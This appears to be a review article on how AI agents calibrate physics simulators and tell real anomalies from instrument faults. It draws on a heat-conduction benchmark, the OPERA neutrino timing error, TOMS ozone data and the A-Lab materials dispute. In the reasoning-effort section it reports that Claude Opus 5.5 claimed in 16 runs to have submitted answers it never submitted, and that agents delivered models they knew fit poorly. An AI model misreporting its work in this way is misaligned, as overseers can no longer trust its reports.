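| Range of effort | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

When a simulator is missing physics, more data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong value. With 91 measurements in the highest range, the estimate is 17 standard deviations below the truth. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020), a paper on heart-cell models, calls such estimates "pseudo-true" values. The stated uncertainty describes how well the analyst knows the pseudo-true value, not how well they know the real one.

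If we add an unknown error term $\delta(x)$ to the simulator and estimate it along with $\beta$, the data alone can't separate the two, because for any value of $\beta$ some $\delta(x)$ matches reality perfectly. In a study of this machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the true efficiency only when they added realistic knowledge about the error. In O'Hagan's version, this knowledge includes the fact that the error is zero at zero effort and grows as effort increases.

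That knowledge also helps in designing a better experiment. Friction matters least at low effort, so the lowest range of effort gives the estimate closest to 0.65. Extrapolating from two well-chosen measurements can get closer still. The ratio $y/x$ is 0.619 at an effort of 1 and 0.591 at 2, and a straight line through these points gives 0.647 at zero effort.

### Scoring an interval

A benchmark that counted only whether intervals contain the truth would reward an agent for reporting enormous ones. Weston and colleagues therefore use an interval score that penalises both width and misses. For a reported interval from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $y$, all as base-10 logarithms,

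$$\text{score} = (u - l) + 40\,\max(0,\, l - y) + 40\,\max(0,\, y - u)$$

Lower scores are better. The factor of 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the share of misses that a 95% interval allows. With this factor, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the 95% interval it actually believes.

Take a plate whose true conductivity is 0.70 and an agent that reports 0.80 to 1.75. The width is $\log_{10}(1.75/0.80) = 0.340$. The truth lies below the interval by $\log_{10}(0.80/0.70) = 0.058$, so the score is

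$$0.340 + 40 \times 0.058 = 2.66$$

An interval of 0.68 to 0.72 would score 0.025. A wide interval that contains the true value, 0.35 to 1.40, would score 0.60, much better than the 8.66 for a narrow interval in the wrong place, 1.15 to 1.25.

### Which agents reported the right properties

Nine models ran each of 93 tasks three times at their default settings. The table shows coverage, the percentage of true property values inside the agents' 95% intervals. A well-calibrated agent should score about 95%. A run without a submission counts as a miss.

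| Model | Missing physics | Coarse solver only | Right simulator on offer | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 37 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
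| Gemma 4 31B | 22 | 37 | 85 | 88 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20 | 77 | 94 | 90 |

The current Claude models and Astra handled coarse solvers and controls almost perfectly, so general carelessness can't explain the misses in the first column. Opus 5.5 always covered the truth when the right simulator was available. When every available simulator was wrong, its coverage was only 30%, though that figure comes from just three tasks.

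Fable and Astra succeeded because their estimates were more accurate, not because their intervals were wider. Astra's estimates were typically off by about 0.2%, with intervals of about 3% either side. Opus's were off by about 17%, with intervals of about 8% either side.

In every run with missing physics, the current Claude models and Astra gave an interval for the forbidden high-power measurement that contained the true temperature. The intervals may have been wide, but a reviewer who checked only the predictions would have passed agents that reported wrong properties.

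### Naming the missing physics was not enough

An agent might fail because it never realises what the simulator is missing, or because it realises and still reports a bad number. To separate these causes, Weston and colleagues had two language models, Opus 5.5 and Astra, judge whether each agent's written conclusions named the hidden effect. The judges didn't know which model had written each conclusion, and they agreed on 98% of conclusions. Nobody checked their verdicts against human judgements.

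The table shows what agents did in the runs where the simulator was missing physics. "Weak heating" means the agent ran at least one experiment at half the original power or less. The last column gives the size of the residuals in the fit the agent used for its final answer.

| Model | Named the effect | Used weak heating | Answered from one dataset | Residuals, as a multiple of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
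| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89% | 50% | 94% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 70% | 96% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 8% | 39% | 21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25% | 42% | 56% | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14% | 7% | 19% | 25.8 |

When Opus named the missing effect, its intervals contained the true value in 77% of cases, which is higher than the implied rate of about 54% for its other runs but far below 95%. Astra's coverage was 100% when it named the effect and 82% when it did not. Astra identified heat loss through the sides in only 1 of 33 runs, yet its coverage on those tasks was 85%.

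An agent that knows a plate has a glued joint doesn't thereby know the plate's conductivity. It can't add the joint to the simulator, so fitting the simulator to the same data will still give the wrong value. The agent needs data that the joint doesn't affect.

An agent can also recognise a fault without finding its cause. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked agents to judge whether programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids were valid. Half the programs contained planted errors, such as a reversed sign. When Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly called a program invalid, its explanation identified none of the planted errors 31% of the time, even with a high thinking setting. It often noticed the numerical problem but blamed the wrong part of the code. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash always found at least one faulty line.

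In Frochte and Schmidt's experiment, agents built and revised the models themselves. Of the 48 usable models that failed, 40 had excessive residuals on the data the agent had fitted them to. In 23 of those 40 cases, the agent mentioned large residuals or a limitation of the model in its report but delivered the model anyway.

### Experiments in which the simulator is accurate

Astra usually designed an experiment that the flawed simulator could describe, and took its answer from that experiment alone. This keeps the simulator inside its validity domain. The right design depends on what is missing:

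| Missing physics | Better experiment | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Conductivity that changes with temperature | Heat gently | The plate stays close to room temperature |
| Radiation from the front face | Heat gently and briefly | The face stays cool and has little time to lose heat |
| Heat loss through the sides | Heat briefly | The run ends before the losses matter |
| Glued joint | Put thermometers inside the plate | The temperature gradient on either side of the joint gives the conductivity of the material |

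When conductivity changes with temperature, gentle heating works best. Suppose conductivity rises by 0.5% per degree. An experiment that warms the plate by an average of 40 degrees will give a conductivity about 20% too high. If the plate warms by only 2 degrees, the error falls to about 1%. Thermometer noise of 0.05 degrees is then 2.5% of the temperature rise, but averaging 100 independent readings cuts this to 0.25%. Gentle heating therefore increases random error, which the agent's interval can describe, but greatly reduces systematic error, which the simulator's uncertainty estimate leaves out.

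The plate with a true conductivity of 0.70 was a task of this kind. Opus ran only strong heating experiments and reported 1.2, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.75, which is the interval scored above. Astra added gentle experiments and reported 0.70, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus already had nearly enough information, because extending a straight line through its two fits to zero heating gives 0.71.

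Radiation is harder to avoid. For a small temperature rise $\Delta T$, a surface at room temperature $T_0$ (in kelvins) loses about $4\varepsilon\sigma T_0^3\,\Delta T$ per unit area, where $\varepsilon$ describes how well the surface radiates and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. While the heat is still near the front of a thick plate, a constant heater power $q$ per unit area warms the face by $(2q/e)\sqrt{t/\pi}$ after time $t$, where $e$ depends only on the material. The share of the heater's power that escapes is therefore

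$$\frac{4\varepsilon\sigma T_0^3\,\Delta T}{q} = \frac{8\varepsilon\sigma T_0^3}{e}\sqrt{\frac{t}{\pi}}$$

The heater power cancels out. Gentle heating removes the part of the heat loss that grows faster than the temperature, but only a shorter run reduces the rest.

Laboratories use the same principle. *Two lock-in amplifiers based 3ω technique* (2025) describes a way to measure thermal conductivity that, unlike steady-state methods, is almost unaffected by heat lost by radiation.

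Sonnet 5.5 tried the right experiment, weak heating, in 48 runs, but in 37 of them it ignored the result and based its answer on data that the simulator fitted badly. Its coverage in those 37 runs was only 49%. A builder could add code that returns the answer to the agent if the final fit's residuals are too large relative to the noise. This would have caught most of Opus's bad fits, though not the motor that created energy.

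### What hints changed

Weston and colleagues then added one of three hints to the prompts of the three Claude 5.5 models. One described good scientific practice, such as checking residuals and refining the grid. Another was a warning that the fit's intervals assume a correct simulator, with an instruction to widen them. The last described Astra's strategy of finding conditions in which the simulator is accurate, confirming that it fits, and using only data from those conditions.

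General advice helped only Opus, and only slightly. The hint to widen intervals had no detectable effect on any of the three models. It suggested estimating the simulator's error by comparing fits to different parts of the data, but this comparison may miss too much of the error. When a simple script used this method on practice tasks with a coarse solver and missing physics, its intervals contained the true value only 47% of the time.

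The strategy hint improved the interval score by a factor of 2.5 for Opus, 1.8 for Haiku and 1.6 for Sonnet, but coverage rose by only 4, 7 and 0 points. The agents' estimates moved closer to the truth, and their intervals shrank as well. Opus's coverage shows where the hint worked:

| Missing physics | Opus, no hint | Opus, strategy hint | Astra, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing conductivity | 73% | 98% | 100% |
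| Glued joint | 77% | 80% | 99% |
| Radiation | 70% | 63% | 93% |
| Side loss | 35% | 32% | 85% |

The hint to heat gently fixed the flaw that gentle heating alone can fix. With radiation, the agents heated gently but didn't also shorten the run. Opus's typical error fell from about 11% to 4%, but its intervals still often missed the true value. The hint didn't help with joints or side losses, which require reasoning about where or when the simulator fails.

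The researchers had written the strategy hint after studying Astra's runs on the same tasks, so they repeated the test on new tasks with the analysis fixed in advance. The scores improved by similar factors (2.2, 1.7 and 1.7).

A hint can work better when the agent can repair the fault. Frochte and Schmidt gave agents a maximum acceptable residual in cases where the same agents had often failed. The agents then succeeded in 13 of 24 runs, compared with none of 9 without the threshold. These runs modelled a mass on a spring and a sled on a spring. Many earlier failures came from drawing straight lines between the recorded input values, which blurred the input's sudden steps. Every successful run used some other method, so the threshold seems to have helped by prompting agents to fix their own numerical error.

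### What more reasoning costs

Most models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. The highest settings changed the results far more than any hint did. The coverage figures below are for tasks with missing physics, and the token counts are the median number written per run.

| Model | Setting | Coverage | Tokens | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Default | 62% | 3,500 | $0.14 |
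| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 76% | 5,100 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 97% | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 93% | 75,700 | $2.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Maximum | 89% | 86,100 | $1.61 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Maximum | 90% | 95,800 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Default | 94% | 3,300 | $1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 100% | 19,200 | $3.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low | 80% | 2,800 | $0.24 |
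| Claude Fable 5.2 | Default | 99% | 20,800 | $1.56 |

At maximum effort, Opus's interval score was 23 times better than at its default and no longer detectably worse than Astra's default. Opus's scores on the controls also improved, so it wasn't simply widening every interval. The effort study took 990 runs and cost $1,097 in fees. Fable's 477 runs came later and cost another $793.

Opus succeeded by choosing the most trustworthy of its data and reporting suitable uncertainty, whereas Astra did so by generating data that the simulator could reproduce. At maximum effort, Opus named the missing effect in 93% of runs and in 99% based its answer on one dataset, but it used weak heating in only 18%.

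Opus's lower coverage at maximum effort is mostly an artefact of the test's limit on input text. In 33 of 198 runs, its long reasoning used up this limit and it never submitted an answer, though in 16 of those runs it stated that it had. With twice the limit, coverage rose to 99%.

Long reasoning didn't help every model. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default, nearly as many as Opus at its maximum, but its coverage was only 38%. Higher effort settings brought no detectable improvement in score for Sonnet 4.5, Gemma or Muse Glimmer, though Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer didn't write much more at those settings. Haiku at maximum effort was good value at nine cents, while Fable at its low setting was less reliable than Astra for a similar number of tokens. A builder can therefore only tell how well a model will do by testing it at the setting they plan to use.

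### Beyond one heated plate

All of these results come from one kind of experiment on simulated samples. Weston and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a broad collection of real problems would rarely come with exact true values. They also say that controlling the flaw in each task lets them trace a failure to its cause and test remedies, and that they can check their simulators against exact solutions. In their view, recognising a wrong model and using measurements to work around it is a general skill. They designed the task generator to work for other subjects and plan to add some.

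The statistical part of this reply is sound, since the same bias appears in O'Hagan's machine and in heart-cell models. Agents also delivered poor fits on Frochte and Schmidt's motors and springs, although many of those failures came from how the agents handled the input data. The ranking of language models is less certain to hold outside heat conduction, because it may depend on how much each one knows about heat experiments.

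The strategy of measuring where the simulator works may be harder to use outside the benchmark. Each flaw in the benchmark fades under conditions that a physicist can predict, such as small temperature rises or short times. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, point out that many biological models have no such obvious limit, so it is hard to know in advance which experiments the model can describe. They studied a cell-signalling model with 48 unknown parameters, for which other researchers had chosen five experiments that should have determined every parameter to within 10%. When White and colleagues used a more detailed model to stand in for reality, those experiments were sensitive to details that the simpler model omitted, and the simpler model predicted less well after it was fitted to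 the results. An agent that uses a flawed simulator to pick the most informative experiment can therefore move further from the conditions where the simulator is accurate.

The simulated samples are also tidier than real ones. Their thermometer noise is random with a known size, whereas a real thermometer may drift or lose contact with the plate. The researchers collected no human results, so we don't know how many experts would have done better with four experiments. For plates whose conductivity changes with temperature, they grade answers against the room-temperature value, and they accept that an average over the experiment would be defensible under some wordings of the task. However, Opus's coverage was only 66% in a group of tasks that explicitly asked for the sample's actual physical properties.

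The benchmark also doesn't let agents add the missing physics to the simulator, which a working scientist would try. The agents could choose between simulators but could not write one. The current models always covered the truth when the right simulator was available, so an agent that can edit the code might do much better if it works out what to add.

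## Separating a real anomaly from a tool error

In the heat-conduction benchmark, the surprising readings were correct and the simulator was incomplete. An agent in a laboratory can't assume this, because a failing instrument also produces surprising readings. The agent has to avoid reporting faults as findings without also rejecting real discoveries. *Future of Artificial Intelligence for Science in Japan 2024 Community Report* (2026) calls anomaly detection "inherently ill-posed". Nobody knows in advance what an unexpected signal will look like, so a method has to be sensitive to rare events while ignoring detector artefacts and software failures.

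### The odds that an odd value is real

Suppose faults affect 2% of an instrument's readings, real anomalies affect 0.01%, and either would produce the unusual value an agent has just received. The odds are then 200 to 1 that a fault caused it.

The agent measures the same thing with an independent method. If the anomaly is real, this method repeats the odd value with probability 0.95. If the first reading was a fault, it does so with probability 0.02. When the value does repeat, the odds of a fault become

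$$\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \times \frac{0.02}{0.95} \approx 4.2$$

A fault is still about four times as likely as an anomaly. A second independent repeat multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.95 again, which gives 0.089, or about 11 to 1 in favour of an anomaly. The same calculation for a million readings looks like this:

| | Faults remaining | Real anomalies remaining | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd value received | 20,000 | 100 | 200 to 1 for a fault |
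| One independent repeat | 400 | 95 | 4 to 1 for a fault |
| Two independent repeats | 8 | 90 | 11 to 1 for an anomaly |

Each method misses 5% of real anomalies, so about ten of the hundred are lost. When the first independent method doesn't reproduce the value, the odds of a fault rise from 200:1 to 3,920:1.

Running the same tool again gives much weaker evidence. If the fault is systematic, the tool returns the unusual value every time whether or not the anomaly is real, so the odds stay at 200 to 1 in favor of a tool error. If half of the faults are systematic and the rest disappear on a second run, one rerun that returns the same value lowers the odds to 100 to 1, and further reruns don't lower them any more.

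The 0.02 figure is the easiest to get wrong, because two instruments that share a contaminated sample can agree as a result of the contamination. If the shared sample raises the figure to 0.2, then after two repeats a fault is about nine times as likely as an anomaly.

### An order for the checks

These odds suggest that an agent should look for common faults first, then spend its effort on evidence that a fault couldn't produce:

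1. **Keep the raw value.** Save the reading with its inputs, instrument settings and software version before anything corrects or replaces it. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) proposes keeping a long-term record of how people use an instrument, alongside records of each sample and each decision.
2. **Check units and inputs.** Confirm that the reading belongs to the right sample and that nobody has changed the software or the units.
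3. **Run a known standard.** Use the same tool on something whose true value is known.
4. **Refine the numerics.** Use a finer grid or tighter settings in a simulation, or refit the measured data with different settings.
5. **Change the method.** Use one that shares as little as possible with the first.
6. **Vary a condition on which the fault and the effect predict different results.**
7. **Call in a person**, and give them the record of the earlier steps.

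Testing a standard can make an expensive measurement unnecessary. Suppose that nine in ten faults would also spoil the result for the standard. If that result is correct, the odds of a fault fall from 200:1 to 20:1. If a second, independent method then reproduces the original finding, an anomaly becomes more than twice as likely as a fault, provided that the remaining faults are no more likely than faults in general to cause the same error in the second method.

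If a check finds a fault, the agent should record it before repairing it, then work out whether the fault explains the size and direction of the odd value. A small fault in the same system doesn't rule out a real anomaly.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, about 730 km away, seemed to travel faster than light. *Some light on "Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector"* (2011), a comment on the result, gives their excess speed as 7.4 km per second. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the distance, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early.

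The starting odds of a fault were much higher than 200 to 1. Neutrinos from a 1987 supernova had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although at much lower energies, whereas OPERA's result implied a difference of about 25 parts in a million. If a physicist put the odds of a fault at a billion to one, then with the repeat probabilities used above, even five independent repeats would leave a fault four times as likely as a real effect.

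OPERA repeated its measurement many times, but the repeats weren't independent because they all relied on the same underground clock. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) analysed 15,223 neutrino events in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, whose revised version contains the corrected result. The three years of data agreed with each other, and the team found no clear difference between day and night or between seasons. In 2011 they also ran a test with very short pulses of protons, which let them time each neutrino individually.

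That clock received its time signal from a GPS receiver through 8.3 km of optical fibre. In December 2011, the physicists began to re-measure the delay in this link and found it 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. A badly connected cable let too little light through, and the slow electronics that detected the light took longer to register the weaker pulse. The clock therefore ran behind, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive earlier than they did.

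This fault shifted the timing in the right direction, but by about 13 nanoseconds more than the anomaly. The physicists also found that the clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, which had the opposite effect. It added as much as 74 nanoseconds to an event's recorded time, depending on when the event fell in the clock's 0.6-second cycle. With both faults corrected, the result was consistent with the speed of light. The neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8.

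The team had checked the fibre against a standard, but too early. In 2006 and 2007 they measured its delay by two methods, one using a portable atomic clock, and the results agreed. The delay changed around August 2008, before they collected any of the data they analysed. An agent should therefore check the tool against its standard close to the time of the surprising reading, since an old calibration can't reveal a fault that developed later.

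The best evidence of when the fault began came from cosmic-ray muons, some of which pass through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. A late clock in OPERA would shift the muons' measured timing, but faster-than-light neutrinos would not. The time difference between the detectors shifted by 73.2 ± 9 nanoseconds around August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. This check is a good example of step 6. The physicists could have done most of it before they announced the anomaly, because the muon records went back to 2007.

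*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) later used a second detector on the same beam, and *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) used new OPERA data collected for the purpose. A separate detector is the more independent check because a loose cable in OPERA's clock can't affect it, though it would still share any error in how CERN timed the beam.

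### Ozone readings that looked too low

The surprising values over Antarctica were real. TOMS, an instrument on a NASA satellite, measured total ozone above each point on Earth. In the early 1980s, its readings over Antarctica became extremely low each September and October. NASA now draws the edge of the ozone hole at 220 Dobson units, the standard unit for total ozone, partly because no observation over Antarctica before 1979 was lower. A developer would have had good evidence for setting a lower limit from that record, but the limit would have flagged these real readings.

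The processing software flagged very low ozone readings as suspect, but it can't have thrown them all away. *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument*, a report on the quality of the data, describes very low TOMS values from 1983 and 1984. This contradicts the popular story that the software hid the ozone hole by discarding such readings. Scientists can go back to a suspect reading if software flags it, but not if software deletes it or replaces it with a more ordinary number.

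The same report shows how a second instrument can mislead. TOMS and a ground instrument at the South Pole agreed well in most years, but in 1983–84 the ground instrument recorded unusually high ozone while TOMS recorded the low values. With the probabilities used above, this failed repeat would make a fault 3,920 times as likely as an anomaly. Yet the ozone hole was real, and the ground readings were the misleading ones. The calculation assumed that the second method would detect a real anomaly 95% of the time, which is reasonable only if someone has recently tested that method too.

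Ozone fell by as much as half in the worst-affected areas. Ground measurements published in 1985 and satellite results published the following year both showed the fall.

The satellite's coverage could also have helped to distinguish a sensor fault from a real effect. A sensor that read low everywhere would have given low values over other continents too. A fault that appeared only when the sun was low would have been harder to rule out, because it could affect only the polar regions. Comparing the Antarctic spring with the Arctic spring would test for this, since the sun is similarly low in both.

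The archive also contained a smaller change that really was an artefact. An improved processing method introduced a 6% to 7% jump at the end of the instrument's fifth year, and users had to apply a table of corrections until NASA reprocessed the older data. An agent that downloaded the whole series without checking the software version could have reported this jump as a change in the atmosphere.

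### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab is an automated laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic materials from computer predictions. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software compares the scattering pattern with the one expected from the target material to determine whether the synthesis worked, and changes the recipe if it didn't. In 2023, the laboratory's team reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 target materials, which it described as new. Human help brought the total to 43.

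Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. They judged that the software had misidentified most of them, and that the rest were correctly identified but already known.

Leeman and colleagues' main criticism concerns the A-Lab's Rietveld refinement, in which software adjusts a proposed crystal structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match shows that the structure could explain the data, but a known material or mixture of known materials might match just as well. If an agent tries to make a compound from elements X, Y and Z, it should first check whether the pattern could come from leftover ingredients, from simpler compounds such as XY and YZ, or from a known compound of all three. They say the A-Lab's analysis didn't check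 this adequately.

In terms of the odds, what matters is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{new material})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{known material})}$$

A close fit means only that the pattern is likely if the material is new. If a known material gives the same pattern, the pattern is just as likely without a discovery, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the pattern is no evidence of a discovery. Rerunning a tool with a systematic fault has the same problem, because the fault would produce the same result again.

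Such matches are common because many crystals are disordered, meaning that two elements share the same positions at random. The computer predictions instead assigned each element its own positions, which produced an ordered, apparently new version of the crystal. Order can add peaks to the X-ray pattern, but if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, they scatter X-rays so similarly that the two versions may look the same in the measurement. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted materials.

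An ordered structure usually has lower symmetry, and therefore more values for the software to adjust. The extra values can improve the fit even when the order isn't real. They therefore recommend the more symmetrical structure when both fit about equally well. They also note that a structure can fit the data well, pass checkCIF and still be wrong.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of its 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive from X-ray data alone. The team also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%, down from the original 71%.

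Szymanski and colleagues say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This gives up the claim that had made the result so surprising. They still disagree with their critics about how many targets the laboratory made. Their new analysis is stronger evidence than the original automated fits because reviewers examined it, but it used the same X-ray patterns. When an ordered and a disordered crystal scatter X-rays almost identically, a more careful reading of the pattern can't distinguish them, so another kind of measurement is needed.

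*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) therefore says the A-Lab should get credit for making target compounds under corrected criteria, not for a settled discovery of 43 new materials. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on checking laboratory robots, still gives the old figure of 41 out of 58 targets made. An agent that relies on one paper for such a number may repeat a claim that its own source has withdrawn, so step 2 should include checking for corrections.

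### How agents handle odd results in automated laboratories

*AEGIS* explains why these mistakes matter more in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses each experiment using the results of earlier ones. A run that fails without reporting an error adds a corrupted result to the data, which then affects which experiments are chosen next. The robot's log may not record the failure, because the robot can carry out every command and the liquid can still end up in the wrong place.

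*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case in detail. The agent, Óptima, sets up and supervises an optimiser, a program that picks the next experiment from past results. The task was to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets met a surface at an angle of 65°. The program that Óptima's specialist agent had written recorded every failed measurement as 180°, the worst possible result.

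The first failure came from a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the equipment couldn't make. After this false reading, the optimiser's next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. Two later failures, with mixtures of 30% to 36% ethanol, happened because a light behind the droplet had moved slightly and the camera software couldn't find the droplet's outline. These mixtures were close to the best results so far, so recording the failures as 180° pushed the optimiser away from the most promising mixtures.

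When Óptima reviewed the results, it recognised that a missing measurement shouldn't count as a bad one. It proposed restarting with only the 18 valid observations and retrying any failed measurement up to twice before leaving it blank. The best angle went from 71.4° at the start to 68.1° after the repair, and a final experiment reached 67.8°. Óptima corrected its own system's mistake, but an experimentalist found the cause. Nobody told Óptima about the light, and it received no camera images that could have revealed the problem.

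In a second experiment, Óptima had to decide whether a chemical reaction's yield of exactly zero was real. The analysis had passed its checks, but the software might have failed to find the product's peak. When the operator asked it to investigate, Óptima retrieved the raw spectrum, confirmed that the instrument had run the intended measurement and estimated the noise. It found a strong signal from another substance but no peak where the product's should have been, so it concluded that the zero was real. The spectrum came from the same instrument, so this check would have missed a fault such as a wrong sample in the tube.

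Óptima also set the software to stop after five zero yields or missing peaks in a row, because that would suggest a broken instrument. The rule's reliability depends on how often real zeros occur. Óptima's campaign had two in 23 experiments, while a human-directed campaign on the same reaction had 27 in 50. If zeros at that higher rate fell at random, about two out of three campaigns of 50 experiments would include five in a row without any fault. Running a known standard after two or three zeros would test the instrument more directly.

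*Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) tested a more limited task. Ordinary software tried to extract one property from each of 203 optical spectra of thin films and failed on 20. For these, an agent could adjust a few settings within fixed limits, accept the result or leave the value blank. It recovered 16 values and left four blank. Because it could leave a blank, the agent didn't have to keep adjusting the settings until it got a number. But the 20 failures were already known, and the agent kept all 183 values the software had returned, so the test doesn't show whether it would have caught a wrong one among them.

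An agent can't separate a real anomaly from a tool error if its choices don't depend on the measurements. In an experiment cited by Möller and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues randomly shuffled an agent's measured outcomes. The agent performed about as well as before, which suggests it was choosing experiments based on what it had learned in training. A builder can run this test on stored data with little effort.

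### What the tests of agents measure

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether agents question false results during simulated investigations drawn from 30 neuroscience papers. An agent proposed what to study, received a description of a result, and then chose whether to repeat the study, move on or draw a conclusion. The software randomly replaced some results with plausible ones that contradicted the paper. The test counted a false result as caught if the agent immediately asked to repeat the study.

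The agents used 2025 models such as GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Cui showed models each false result in isolation and asked whether it was scientifically valid, many models were right only about half the time. During the full investigation, agents sometimes caught fewer than half of the false results. Cui concludes that a long task makes their judgement worse.

The comparison with 50% is weaker than it looks, because guessing scores 50% only when a model must answer yes or no. In the investigation, agents almost never asked to repeat a study with a true result. Suppose an agent asked to repeat 30% of studies with false results and 1% of studies with true ones. It would score below 50% because it missed 70% of the false results, but its requests would still be useful evidence, because they would be 30 times as likely after a false result as after a true one.

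InquiTree is also easier than a real laboratory in one respect. Its software chooses false results at random, so repeating a study can remove them, whereas a systematic fault like OPERA's would recur each time. Because the false results contradict the published findings, an agent that distrusted anything surprising would also do well. Cui doesn't separately score true results that are surprising, so the test can't show whether an agent would reject a real discovery.

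*DISCERN* (2026) tests eight agents on 203 life-science tasks, in which some datasets contain planted defects and matching ones are clean. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests whether agents change their answers when researchers remove or reverse the evidence in the data, using five models and 2,944 runs. An agent should reject a planted defect but follow reversed evidence, even when the reversed result contradicts what it learned in training. *LabRobFail* (2026) tests whether models can detect and locate simulated robot failures and grade their severity.

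None of these studies measures how well agents tell a real anomaly from a tool error that produces the same odd value. *DISCERN* has the closest design, but its clean data doesn't test whether agents recognize a real anomaly. Builders don't yet have a measurement of how much an agent's verdict of "real" or "fault" should change their estimate of the odds that an anomaly is real.
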